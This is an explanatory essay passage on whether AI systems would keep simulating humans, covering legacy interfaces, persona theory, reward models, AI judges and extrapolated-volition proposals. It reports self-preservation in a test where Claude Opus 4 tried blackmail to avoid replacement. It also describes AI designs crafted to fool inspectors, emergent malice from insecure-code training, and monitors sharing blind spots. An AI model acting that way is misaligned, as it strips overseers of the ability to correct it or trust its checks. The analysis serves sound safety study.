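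A legacy interface is a screen, form, language or procedure designed for people and kept after most of its users are machines. Online shops' web pages could become legacy interfaces, since most of the agent orders in Forter's data went through the same pages that people use. But legacy interfaces would keep simulated people in use only if the interfaces lasted and the machines using them needed a model of a person. For 40 years, economists have argued about how long old designs last, mostly using the example of the typewriter keyboard.

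### The keyboard that outlived its purpose

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the keyboard to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who built a typewriter in 1867. Its typebars, the metal arms that carried the letters, jammed when a typist struck them in quick succession. Sholes spent years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams, and mechanics at the arms maker Remington finished the QWERTY layout in 1873. By the 1890s other companies sold machines that had no typebars to jam. Some had an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. But between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of those machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

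David's explanation is that a typewriter was useful to an office only if someone there could type on it. Each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more attractive to employers, and each new machine made QWERTY more attractive to learners. Typists couldn't easily unlearn a layout, but manufacturers could change one cheaply, so it paid to "adapt machines to the habits of men", in David's words, even if another layout was better.

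A small lead can grow into complete dominance this way. Suppose that when a fraction $q$ of typists use QWERTY, the chance that the next learner picks it is

$$p = \frac{q^2}{q^2 + (1-q)^2}$$

This rule is invented, but under it the leader attracts more than its current share, as David's argument requires. At 50% neither layout has an advantage. If chance puts QWERTY at 60%, the next learner picks it 69% of the time, and at 80% that rises to 94%. One layout eventually takes the whole market, and early accidents determine which one, a process economists call path dependence.

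Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was almost no evidence that QWERTY was worse than its best-known rival, the Dvorak keyboard. David had relied on a wartime US Navy experiment in which the gain from retraining typists on Dvorak repaid the cost within ten days. *Typing Errors* (1996), a version of Liebowitz and Margolis's argument in *Reason* magazine, describes the Navy's report. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak became 75% faster, while 18 given more training on QWERTY became only 28% faster. But the report measured the two groups differently. For the QWERTY group, it used the average of the first four tests as the starting speed and the average of the last four as the final speed. Averaging the first four alone cut the measured gain by almost half. The Navy's leading expert on such studies was August Dvorak, who owned the patent on the keyboard,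 and a later researcher reported that Dvorak had run the experiment himself.

A more careful government test in the 1950s had the opposite result. Ten typists needed over 100 hours of practice on Dvorak to regain their old speed. After that, they improved more slowly than ten matched typists who practised on QWERTY.

The argument over QWERTY continues. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) agrees with David that historical circumstances shaped the keyboard, but finds that in 1873 the layout was close to the best available solution to a temporary problem. Galbraith and Kay, in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), treat the layout as a deliberate design tied to a competitive strategy. *Battle of the Keys* (2021), a post on the history blog Jane Takes On History, quotes a 2009 laboratory study by Hossain and Morgan that found no case of people staying with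 an inferior product.

Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger argument about Dvorak, because the Navy experiment is too weak to support David's conclusion. QWERTY is therefore poor evidence that markets keep bad designs, but it is still good evidence that a design can survive when the alternatives aren't much better, which may be true of many websites.

The QWERTY layout outlasted typebars by many decades, but nobody has to model a typebar to make or use a modern keyboard. A web form could likewise outlast its human users without AI systems having to simulate them.

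### Screens or machine protocols?

The obstacles that kept typists on one keyboard layout are much smaller for AI agents. Each typist would have to be retrained separately, but a developer can train one agent and copy it. An agent can also use several kinds of interface, so a shop can add one for machines without shutting out agents that still use its web pages.

Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web*, argued that shops and other sites should do this. An agent working from a screenshot can't see what is inside a closed menu. It can find this in the page's code, but the code can run to more than a million tokens, and reading it at each of 20 steps could cost about $40 for one task at the prices of the time. Agents can instead use a site's API, a set of commands that lets one program control another, but APIs usually allow far fewer actions than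 the page does. Lù and colleagues proposed a new kind of interface that would give agents only the information and actions they need. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) presents a similar idea, defining an agent interface by its structured inputs, explicit meanings and predictable results.

Since then, agents have become much better at using screens. In an early test of 369 computer tasks, the best agent completed less than 12.2% and people completed 72.4%, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026). In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) gave the same model either a screen or an API for four kinds of task, such as finding a place in a 3D building or marking an object in a video. The model scored higher with the screen on two of them and with the API on the other two, and the gap was never more than four points.

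Agents can still be slower when they use a screen instead of typed commands. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared the two on 343 tasks in 14 applications. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.0% of the tasks through the screen and 67.2% with commands, but it took 622 seconds per task with the screen and 141 with commands. GPT-5.4 completed 75.2% through the screen, at 288 seconds per task.

Typed commands are an old human interface, and they compete well with newer protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to give agents a catalogue of tools. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), two agent programs without MCP support finished every run of a software task using ordinary command-line tools. When agents had MCP tools, they used them exclusively in only six of 21 runs. The study covered a single task, but it suggests that agents won't necessarily switch to a machine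 protocol when one is available.

Aggarwal and Welleck built four new applications with buttons, viewers and menus for an AI agent to operate. They gave the applications screens because agents had already learned to use them, much as typewriter makers adopted QWERTY because typists had already learned it. Human-style interfaces could therefore spread to places where no human has ever used one.

Investors are also funding web services built for AI agents rather than people. Four startups that build them have raised $515 million this year, according to PYMNTS's *Startups Raise $515 Million to Build AI Agents Their Own Internet* (2026). One of them, Exa, handles 2 billion requests a month. Linq, which runs messaging for agents, announced $90 million in new funding in November. Firecrawl raised $75 million and opened a library where agents can reach data providers, who get paid for what they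 supply. This funding shows that investors expect agents to need their own services, but it isn't evidence that agents are leaving the human web.

Payment systems built for people are more likely to be replaced outright. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, points out that card processors typically charge at least 30 cents per payment, while an agent might want to pay a tenth of a cent for one answer from an AI model, which would make the fee 300 times the price. Xu proposes that agents pay each other on blockchains, shared digital ledgers where a user needs a cryptographic key but no passport or bank account. Blockchains may not be the best replacement, but with fees that high relative to the price, something will probably replace cards for such small payments.

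Most websites offer a smaller saving. If a machine interface costs a shop $2,000 and saves 5 cents an order, it pays for itself after 40,000 orders, which a small shop may never reach. Lù and colleagues suggest that coding agents could do some of the programming. If that cut the cost to $50, 1,000 orders would be enough. Cheaper programming would weaken the persistence argument, which depends largely on old systems being expensive to replace. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends that agents use structured commands where they are adequate and the screen where they aren't. The web as a whole may well develop that way.

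### Would AI systems keep talking in words?

Human language could outlast every other interface built for people. The agents in Anthropic's office market haggled in English, and even some systems built for machines use ordinary language. *Agentic Web* (2025) describes Microsoft's NLWeb, which gives websites an interface where agents ask questions in natural language.

But language models compute with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, rather than with words. They turn each token into a vector, pass it through many layers, and store intermediate results from each layer in a KV cache. They then use this cache to produce the next token. *Agent Primitives* (2026) explains that the next token depends on the cache and not on the words themselves. A developer can therefore attach one agent's cache to another's, and the second agent can carry on without any text from the first.

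In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), an agent sends the vectors from its last layer instead of a written message, and a small trained network adjusts them for the receiver. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026) studies a method in which the sender works through steps that exist only as vectors, so some of what it sends may never have been words. In *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), the sender transmits a cache from a single layer, because sending one from every layer takes a lot of data.

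These methods are easiest to use inside one company. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) notes that copies of the same model can share caches directly, while different models generally need a learned translation between them. Yusuf Rossi's agent and the shop's agent might run on models from rival developers, and neither side would want to share internal states that could reveal the most it would pay or the least it would accept. Both sides would also need a record that a court could read if the keyboard never arrived. Agents acting for different parties are therefore likely to keep using words the longest, while teams of identical agents could stop much sooner.

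### A form doesn't need a person

However long these interfaces last, using one doesn't require a simulated human. A returns form might have boxes for a first name, an order number and a reason. Rossi's agent can work out what goes in each box without predicting how a person would feel about the form or where they would get confused.

The way developers train agents to use screens supports this. Aggarwal and Welleck describe how developers teach a model where to click by pairing screenshots with the name and position of every button, which software can report. Developers then use reinforcement learning, with programs that generate tasks and check whether the agent has completed them. Neither stage needs anyone to play a human user. A shop could test whether its old website still worked for agents by running copies of them, as it would with any AI customer.

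Simulated people would still be useful where humans and AI systems used the same software. A hospital might have AI systems order its supplies through the same screens that nurses use. Anyone redesigning those screens might test them on a simulated nurse before a real one, to see whether a tired nurse could still find the right button. Lù and colleagues want people to be able to pause an agent partway through a task and change its instructions, and a developer could use simulated people to test that too. In both cases, the demand for simulated people comes from the remaining human users, even if they are few, and not from the age of the software.

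Some systems and rules also depend on how people behave or react. Many websites use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to let people in and keep programs out. A CAPTCHA's designer needs to know what people can do, and a program built to get past one may need to behave like a person. Consumer law often prohibits advertisements that would mislead an ordinary buyer. If that rule stayed in force after AI agents took over shopping, a company might still test its advertisements on simulated buyers to prove that it had complied.

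The advertising example is the strongest support for the persistence argument, because the rule could lead companies to simulate humans even if no humans were left to buy anything. But a rule that protects human buyers would have little purpose without any, and whoever made the laws could easily repeal it. Until then, a company might need a few thousand simulated buyers for each advertisement, or fewer if the regulator accepted old results. CAPTCHAs would probably disappear sooner, because a shop whose customers were nearly all machines would lose sales by blocking them.

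Legacy interfaces therefore add little to the demand for simulated humans. Most can keep working without them, and the exceptions mostly depend on real people who are still there.

### Are AI assistants characters?

Human writing may have shaped the AI systems themselves more deeply. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that an AI assistant is something like a character in a story that a language model writes. All three work at Anthropic and credit the basic idea to earlier writers.

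In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of books, articles and web pages. To continue a story in which David secretly wants the job that Linda has asked him to recommend her for, the model has to work out what each of them knows and wants. Marks and colleagues argue that it therefore learns to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. They argue that post-training, in which developers adjust the model on conversations between a user and a character called the Assistant, mostly refines one of these personas and doesn't build a new kind of mind.

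If training selects a character, that would explain a strange experimental result. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests, and the models then expressed a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. Someone who slips security holes into other people's programs is more likely to be malicious. When the researchers used much the same code but had the user ask for it to be insecure, the wider change didn't appear, which fits the same explanation because writing insecure code on request is weak evidence of a person's character.

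Assistants also sometimes describe themselves as human. Claude has written about "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar, and a Claude model that ran a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. The agent in Anthropic's office market that said it had been busy moving house is another example.

Researchers can also identify patterns of activity inside models that correspond to particular traits, and this evidence is harder to dismiss as a habit of speech. In a version of GPT-4o that had turned malicious after narrow training, the pattern that most strongly controlled its behaviour was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. Another study found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other personas. This direction existed before post-training, when it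 seemed to represent helpful, professional humans.

Other results fit less well. Models have made mistakes that few people would make, such as calling 9.11 larger than 9.9, though Marks and colleagues attribute these to the limited abilities of the underlying language model, which is like an author who doesn't know a fact that the character should know. A coin-toss experiment is harder to explain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message about a coin toss in which heads meant the Assistant would get a harmless probability problem and tails meant it would have to help poison a water supply. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while its pre-trained version usually gave each side about an even chance. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that was supposed to be the user's.

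Marks and colleagues don't claim to know how complete their account is. At one extreme, the language model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. At the other, it is an alien actor that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop. An intermediate possibility is a simple mechanism that switches between personas. It might, for example, keep choosing whichever persona holds a user's attention, even if none of the personas wants attention.

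### Would a human-like AI principal be a simulated human?

If the persona account is right, AI principals descended from today's assistants could be simulated human-like characters. An economy run by them might be full of simulated humans, even if no one ordered any. Marks and colleagues don't discuss this, so the argument from here on is inference.

The simulated humans that developers use for testing stand in for people. An AI principal usually wouldn't, even if it did a job that people used to do. Before electronic computers, people employed as "computers" did long calculations by hand, and a pocket calculator now does their work without simulating them. Similarly, an AI system that ran a power station for its own purposes would have taken over a human job, but nobody would use it to find out what a human manager would do.

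The comparison with a calculator isn't entirely fair, because a calculator contains no model of a person. On the persona account, an assistant draws on what the language model learned about people whenever it decides what to say. The same language model could play both Rossi and the agent that serves him. Both characters would be built the same way, but only Rossi would count as a simulated human, because the shop uses him to learn how customers behave.

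Someone more concerned with minds than with market research might reasonably draw the line elsewhere. Anthropic considers it plausible but highly uncertain that AI systems have experiences. If they do, and those experiences resemble ours, a human-like AI principal might matter morally much as a simulated person would. It still wouldn't belong to one of Bostrom's ancestor simulations, because it would live in its own present and know it was an AI.

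That knowledge is also a reason not to call it human. Marks and colleagues report that patterns associated with chatbots and video-game characters are often active when an assistant talks to a user. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a sentence about its secret goal, it completed the sentence with "making paperclips", a standard goal for dangerous machines in stories about AI. People wrote those stories, but the character in them isn't a person. Each new generation of models is also trained on text about earlier assistants, so later assistants may increasingly imitate them.

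Further training could make AI systems less like people. Programs have learned superhuman chess and Go by reinforcement learning from a random start, with no human games to copy, so a system can pursue a goal without a persona. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would give language models more opportunities to do this too, especially in tasks where they have no human character to imitate, such as running hundreds of factories at once. But they hadn't noticed their account becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal.

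One of their reasons for expecting personas to last may already be weakening. They observed that developers train assistants to talk the way a helpful person would, rather than to write strange text that moves robot arms. Nine months later, Aggarwal and Welleck trained an ordinary vision-language model, which takes in images and text, to write that kind of text. Its written commands for two robot arms succeeded in 56% of attempts at two tasks, compared with 59% for a model designed for robots. Aggarwal and Welleck expect one model eventually to write code, operate computers and control robots. Their experiment didn't test whether the robot training changed the model's character, and a model could perhaps learn to move an arm without such a change, as a person can learn to drive.

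Messages made of vectors could have a larger effect. Training a model to write for people tends to keep it close to human ways of expressing things, but training it to exchange internal states with its own copies would reward whatever worked. The first AI principals might seem quite human, because reusing what a model has learned from human writing takes less work than starting again. Their successors would stay that way only if being human-like kept helping them or someone insisted on it.

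## Would AI systems need models of people to keep serving human wishes?

An AI delegate has to guess what its user wants many times a day. Suppose Yusuf Rossi's agent finds the right keyboard in a shop that charges $12 more but delivers tomorrow. The agent could ask Rossi whether that is worth it, but it would save him little work if it asked about every choice. It could instead use a model of Rossi, or of people in general, to predict which option he would want, and choose that one. Such a model is an alignment anchor, meaning a model of human judgement or wishes that serves as the standard for an AI system's conduct.

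Models of people could stay useful for keeping AI systems serving human wishes much longer than for simulating customers, because AI systems could be required to serve people who no longer buy anything or talk to machines.

### Predicting a rating

The simplest alignment anchor is a reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate an AI system's answers. To build one, developers collect pairs of answers to the same request and ask people which of the two is better. They then train a model to give every answer a score, so that the answer people preferred usually gets the higher one. Under the usual formula, if answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a person prefers A is

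$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A one-point lead means that about 73% of people would choose A, and a three-point lead means about 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit people's recorded choices as closely as possible. The reward model can then score new answers during reinforcement learning without anyone reading them.

This saves a lot of human work. A person who took five minutes to read and rate each of the 64,000 conversations in the training pass that Jain and Sandhu priced would need about 5,300 hours, or more than two and a half years of full-time work.

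A reward model is a very simple simulated human. It summarizes what the people who supplied the ratings, who may not have included Rossi, tended to approve of, but it has no name or memory and cannot talk.

### Standing in for an overseer

A single score is a poor way to check a long piece of work, such as a week of bookkeeping. Developers can instead instruct a language model to judge the work. This AI judge reads the request, the rules and a log of what the agent did, checks whether the agent broke the rules or missed the purpose of the request, and gives a verdict with reasons. The verdict can serve as a reward in training. The judge can also monitor an agent in everyday use and hold a payment until the judge approves it.

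Developers can change an AI judge's standard by rewriting a sentence of its instructions, whereas a reward model needs new ratings. But a judge may reach its verdict without any human ratings of similar work. In that case, people influence the verdict through the judge's instructions and whatever it learned about human judgement in training.

Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes a more ambitious arrangement between an AI called Arthur and an overseer called Hugh. Arthur takes whichever action Hugh would rate most highly if he considered it. Because the rating is hypothetical, the Hugh who gives it can have powerful computers, many assistants, the benefit of hindsight and a very long time to think. Arthur therefore has to predict the ratings of a Hugh who has never existed, and the real Hugh's past ratings are only a rough guide.

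### What would people want after long reflection?

Some researchers would define an AI's whole purpose indirectly, for example as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, instead of writing its values down. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes this approach. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the value of a possible future as how good a person would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection.

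*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known proposal of this kind. In its example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. To help him, an AI could take a model of his mind, add the fact that the diamond is in box B, and see which box this better-informed Fred would choose. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition".

The AI also gives the modelled Fred more time to think, then makes him more like the person he wishes he were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred never justifies killing, a Fred with less hatred would be horrified. The AI does the same for everyone, lets the modelled people influence each other as real people do, and looks for wishes that they share. Yudkowsky tentatively suggested that a strong and clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one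 held by 60%, and that the AI should need more agreement to do something than to refrain from it. When the predictions become too uncertain, a newly built AI should leave the matter open, call a programmer or shut down.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea, starts from the people who currently exist. It recommends the proposal only to developers who are extremely confident that they can align a very advanced AI with a complicated goal.

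*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) tries to make such a goal precise. In outline, a model of one person goes into an imaginary environment with enormous computing power and as much time as it needs, and the values it finally settles on become the AI's goal. Nobody has to run this simulation, because the AI only has to reason about how it would probably end, much as a mathematician can prove things about a number too long to write out. But even an AI that is very capable in the real world might be unable to work out what such a remote process would produce. Christiano thought the proposal was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences, but didn't consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI.

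### Human checkers are expensive

A company will use a model of human judgement only if that beats paying for the real thing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* gives a reason to expect that it often will. As AI makes work itself cheap, the paper argues, the scarce input becomes human time to check it. Let $w$ be the checker's wage, $t$ the time before anyone can tell whether the work was good, and $S$ the checker's experience. Let $\xi$ be the amount of computation that an AI check needs and $K$ the computing power available. The cheaper option costs

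$$c = \min\left(\frac{wt}{S},\ \frac{\xi}{K}\right)$$

Suppose a lawyer charges $50 to check a contract that an AI system has drafted, and the same check by an AI judge costs $5. If computing power becomes ten times as plentiful, the price of the AI check falls to 50 cents, while the lawyer still charges $50.

Every time the lawyer corrects a draft, the firm gets another example of expert judgement to train on, which improves the imitation. The paper calls this effect the Codifier's Curse. One lawyer could refuse to supply these examples, but another with similar experience would probably take the fee. Automation also removes the routine jobs in which junior lawyers used to learn, so experienced checkers could become even scarcer.

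However, when checking is expensive, a firm can also skip it. In a simplified version of the paper's argument, suppose that skipping the check would cause $30 of damage per contract on average. A firm liable for all of the damage would pay $5 for an AI check but not $50 for a lawyer, while a firm liable for only a tenth of it, or $3, would pay for neither. The demand for simulated overseers therefore depends on both liability and the price of experts.

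Some work needs no model of human judgement because there is an easier way to test it. One example in the paper is a mathematical proof, which people can check without knowing how the AI found it. An anchor is most useful for work like Rossi's shopping, where quality depends on what someone wants.

AI checks could also be less reliable than they look. Suppose the drafting system makes a serious mistake in 2% of contracts. A checker who has independent knowledge and misses 10% of these mistakes would leave one in every 500 contracts. An AI judge that learned from the same text as the drafting system might share its blind spots and miss 60%, leaving a mistake in about one in 83. The firm would record every contract as checked in both cases. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that shared blind spots will be a severe problem, but it assumes the size of the effect rather than measuring it.

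### How accurate are the models?

The experiment by Suh and colleagues suggests how an anchor can go wrong, because AI judges gave high scores to an assistant that real people liked no better than the untrained original. Even an accurate judge is of little use if the conversations it scores are unrealistic. The role-playing simulated user was probably most of the problem here, since people did prefer the assistant that had practised on a more realistic simulated user under the same judges.

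Language models playing customers have also been too generous when they rate an agent's work. This matters less in training, because a judge that adds ten points to every answer still ranks the better answer first. But a judge that decides whether to approve a payment has to compare the work with a fixed standard, and ten extra points would let bad work through.

Yudkowsky hoped that whole populations would be easier to predict than individuals. An approximate model might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on something after reflection, without knowing what any one of them would say. This is reasonable if the errors are independent. When 80% of people agree with a statement, a random sample of 10,000 gives a margin of error of about one percentage point at 99% confidence. But a model's errors can all be in the same direction, as in the survey example from Huang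 and colleagues, and simulating all eight billion people wouldn't correct them.

Developers can find such an error in a reward model by collecting new ratings from people, but they have no comparable way to test a prediction of what humanity would want after fifty years of reflection, because that reflection hasn't happened. The evidence is therefore relevant to reward models and AI judges, but barely relevant to idealised references.

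### Why not ask people?

While people are alive, an AI system can ask them what they want, which is often better than using any model. Fred's problem with the boxes disappears if someone shows him what is inside and asks him again. Yudkowsky thinks that, between humans, Fred's disagreement should settle the matter once he has heard the argument, because people are bad at predicting each other and too fond of interfering for someone else's good.

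Asking takes time, though. If Rossi's agents made 10,000 small choices a day and he spent ten seconds on each, he would need about 28 hours. If they asked him about only one choice in a hundred, he would need about 17 minutes, but they would have to pick the right hundred questions. If a wrong guess about fast delivery costs Rossi $12 and an interruption annoys him as much as losing 50 cents, the agent should ask when the chance of a wrong guess is above about 4%. It needs a model of Rossi to estimate that chance. A better model would let it ask fewer questions, but even an agent that asks often needs some model.

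People also can't always judge what they are asked to approve. Rossi can say he wants a comfortable retirement, but he can't easily tell whether a 40-year investment plan will provide one. He would have to rely on an expert or on a model of what an expert would say.

Asking people also keeps the standard up to date. A reward model reflects what people approved of when it was built. If 2% of its still-correct judgements went out of date each year, half of them would be wrong after about 35 years. Developers can prevent this by collecting new ratings. AI systems that keep learning while in use could correct many errors themselves, but they could make things worse if they learned mainly from each other. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* compares this to photocopying a photocopy, with each generation of AI a little further from the human original.

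An out-of-date anchor could also prevent people from changing their minds. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Many would have been appalled by the end of slavery, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. An AI that held society to the average judgement of 1800 would have blocked changes that most people now consider moral progress. His proposal tries to avoid this by predicting how people's views would develop, but that requires a much more detailed model than a record of what they approved of.

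It also makes mistakes harder to recognise, because a prediction of moral progress would probably horrify us in places whether or not it was correct. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted result and answer only yes or no, but that person would face the same difficulty. He saw the process as temporary. As people became wiser and better informed, their decisions would come closer to their volitions, until they could vote instead.

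### The risks of knowing people well

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that AI safety researchers should put more effort into systems that don't model people. Its main example is an AI that designs a city's public transport. Engineers test the AI on made-up cities, and its designs look good. This is strong evidence that the designs are good if the AI knows nothing about people, but weaker evidence if it has a model of what people approve of, because it may have found designs that merely look good to them.

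Suppose, as an illustration, that half of an AI's designs are good, and that inspectors approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then 90% of the approved designs are good. If the AI learns what inspectors overlook, so that they approve 60% of its bad designs instead of 10%, only 60% of the approved designs are good. The inspectors have done the same work, but their approval is much weaker evidence that a design is good.

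But an AI that understands passengers should also design better transport for them. If 80% of its designs were good before inspection, 86% of the approved ones would be good even with the weaker inspection. The city would do almost as well as in the first case, but it would depend much more on the AI and much less on the inspectors.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about mistakes in building the system, such as a programming error that makes an AI pursue the opposite of its goal. In that case, an AI that solved puzzles would do less harm than one that knew in detail what people value. An accurate model of people would also give an AI most of what it needs to manipulate them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes tests by Anthropic in which an AI system at a simulated company learned from emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. When blackmail was the only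 way to avoid replacement, Claude Opus 4 tried it in 84% to 96% of runs, depending on the conditions. Claude Opus 4 is old now, and the scenario was deliberately extreme, but the attempt would make no sense without some idea of what an engineer would fear.

Someone could extort even a well-behaved AI that cared about human welfare by threatening to hurt people unless it cooperated. Kumar and Garrabrant also see a small risk that a system trained to predict goal-seeking people will end up with parts that seek goals of their own.

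Their alternative is hard to carry out. A system that can prove theorems or build things atom by atom still needs someone to turn human wishes into tasks it can perform, and the transport problem itself contains information about passengers. Refusing to model people would also rule out much human oversight, because corrections give a system information about its overseers. Kumar and Garrabrant noted that an AI trained on human text and video was much more likely to develop human models than one trained in an artificial world. Today's language models were trained on human text, so it is largely too late to keep human models out of them. Developers can still limit the information a system has about its inspectors, and some of the methods the essay recommends, such as containment and reliable ways to interrupt a system, are useful whether or not it models people.

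### Could the model itself matter morally?

A sufficiently detailed model of a person might have experiences. Bostrom calls mistreating such a simulated being "mind crime". Kumar and Garrabrant point out that models of humans are especially likely to share whatever makes humans matter.

A reward model seems unlikely to suffer. One with 10 billion parameters needs about $2 \times 10^{13}$ operations to score an answer of 1,000 tokens. At the lowest estimate Bostrom cites for running a human brain, $10^{14}$ operations per second, that is enough computation for about a fifth of a second of brain activity. This doesn't prove that the reward model feels nothing, but it almost certainly isn't replicating a brain's processes in fine detail.

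Serving people's idealised wishes raises a more serious problem. Yudkowsky mentions observing what a person would think after fifty years of growing up. If an AI did that for eight billion people, using models detailed enough to have experiences, it would create 400 billion years of conscious life. Some of those lives might be miserable, and the AI would presumably end them all once it had learned what people want.

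Yudkowsky replied that people can imagine each other without creating new people in their heads, and that an AI could do the same. With conscious models banned, the AI might predict individuals less well but still be able to predict humanity's shared wishes. But he thought the ban might bias the results, particularly on moral questions such as which simulations count as conscious, and he left the problem open.

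### Three possible worlds

Whether AI systems would keep such models depends on whom they are bound to serve:

| World | Can AI systems ask people? | Useful anchor |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems serve living humans | Yes | A learned summary of human judgement, with regular questions to keep it accurate |
| AI systems serve the wishes of humans who are gone | No | Old records for familiar cases, and perhaps detailed simulations for new ones |
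| AI systems have no bond to humans | It makes no difference | None |

The argument for anchors is strongest while humans are alive. It doesn't require them to have money, so it could still hold after the loss of economic power that Kulveit and colleagues describe, provided AI systems still had to follow human wishes. These systems would mostly need learned summaries of people. Rossi's agent can predict most of his choices from earlier ones and ask him about the rest, so it doesn't have to run a copy of him thinking about keyboards for a year. There could be an enormous number of anchor checks, but very few would involve anything like a simulated mind.

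If humans died out and left AI systems bound to their wishes, those systems would be like executors carrying out a will. They could carry out some wishes without a model of a person. An AI told to keep a museum open could just keep it open. But if the sea began to flood the building, the AI would have to decide whether the museum's founders cared more about the building or the paintings, without being able to ask them. As the world moved further from anything people had rated or written about, old records would become less useful, so it would become more valuable to simulate in detail how those people would have thought about the new situation. Human extinction could therefore increase demand for the most detailed simulated humans, even though there would be no human customers left.

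A simulation might not be enough to keep the AI systems loyal, however. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* treats alignment as something that people have to maintain. It measures alignment, $\tau$, from 0 to 1. If $T$ is the human time spent on steering and checking AI, $\Delta$ is how far AI's abilities exceed what people can check, and $\eta$ is how quickly unchecked systems drift, alignment changes at the rate

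$$\frac{d\tau}{dt} = (1 - \tau)T - \tau\eta\Delta$$

Alignment settles at $T/(T + \eta\Delta)$, which is 0.75 for illustrative values of 0.3 per year for $T$ and 0.1 per year for $\eta\Delta$. The paper doesn't consider a world without humans, but in such a world $T$ would be zero and alignment would halve about every seven years. Simulated overseers might be able to replace the missing human time. But if they shared the blind spots of the systems they checked, they might approve each small departure from what people had wanted, and no humans would be left to notice the change.

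AI systems might also need models of people only briefly. Yudkowsky intended his process to run at the start and to produce whatever system humanity would want next. AI systems that served the dead could run one huge simulation, store the conclusions and follow them. They would need to run it again only for questions the conclusions didn't cover.

An AI principal with no bond to humans has no use for an alignment anchor. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* contrasts two views of a world in which such systems use most of the resources. They could be parasites that consume wealth without producing anything of human value, or our successors, whose consumption matters as much as ours. Which view is right affects whether we should try to prevent such a world, but not whether its systems would need models of human wishes. They might have learned a great deal about people from human writing and still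 have no reason to predict what Rossi would have wanted.

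## Would AIs with no human customers simulate humans for reasons of their own?

If an AI principal that wants as much gold as possible is still running after the last human has died, nobody pays it, instructs it or checks its work. It has no human shoppers to prepare for and no human wishes to serve, so only $R$ is left in the formula for the total number of simulated episodes.

This AI would still need information, and some of it might be about people. Writers on AI risk have argued since at least 2012 about whether that would be reason enough to simulate people. Most of the motives they have proposed concern other AIs more than humans.

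### Predicting strangers

If the gold-seeking AI spread through space, it might eventually meet another AI that wanted the same matter for something else. Long before then, it would have to decide how many resources to devote to defence without having seen a rival. Its own origins would be its only full record of a species building an AI. It could simulate that period many times with small changes and note what kind of AI resulted, then do the same for imaginary species.

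*Our Reality*, a forum post, describes a scenario in which our world is one of these simulations, run by a "paperclip maximizer", the stock example of a powerful AI with a goal no human would share. The post argues that possible AIs are far more varied than the evolved minds that might build them, so simulating the builders is a manageable way to find out which AIs are common. Simulating the builders would also be safer than simulating a finished superintelligence, which might influence the world outside the simulation.

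More runs would give a better answer, but with diminishing returns, as in commercial testing. If the AI wanted to know what fraction of civilizations build an AI that attacks strangers, an estimate ten times as precise would take a hundred times as many runs. Looking for rare but dangerous rivals is a better reason to keep running simulations, since the AI would need about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing a kind of rival that appears in one civilization in a million.

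*Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar project, the "Fermi simulation", in which an AI would simulate many civilizations to estimate how often they arise and survive. The name refers to the puzzle of why we see no aliens. The paper also suggests that an AI might test a new version of itself by replaying the period in which AI first appeared.

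An AI that expected never to meet any rivals would not need to predict them. Intelligent life may be very rare, and the expansion of the universe keeps distant civilizations apart, so *Our Reality* lists this possibility among the ways its argument could fail.

### Bargaining with strangers

An AI might also want to cooperate with others that are too far away to exchange messages. In acausal trade, each side does something the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same. Suppose two such AIs can each make 10 units of what they want, or give up one of those units to make five units of what the other wants. If both give up a unit, each ends up with 14 units of what it wants.

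Neither can check that the other has kept the bargain, so each has to infer what the other wants and how it makes decisions. Turchin and colleagues suggest simulating the origins of AIs for this purpose. This seems a weak motive to me. In this example, the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the chance of getting five units in return is above 20%, and a simulation of one possible species is unlikely to justify that much confidence about an AI nobody has observed.

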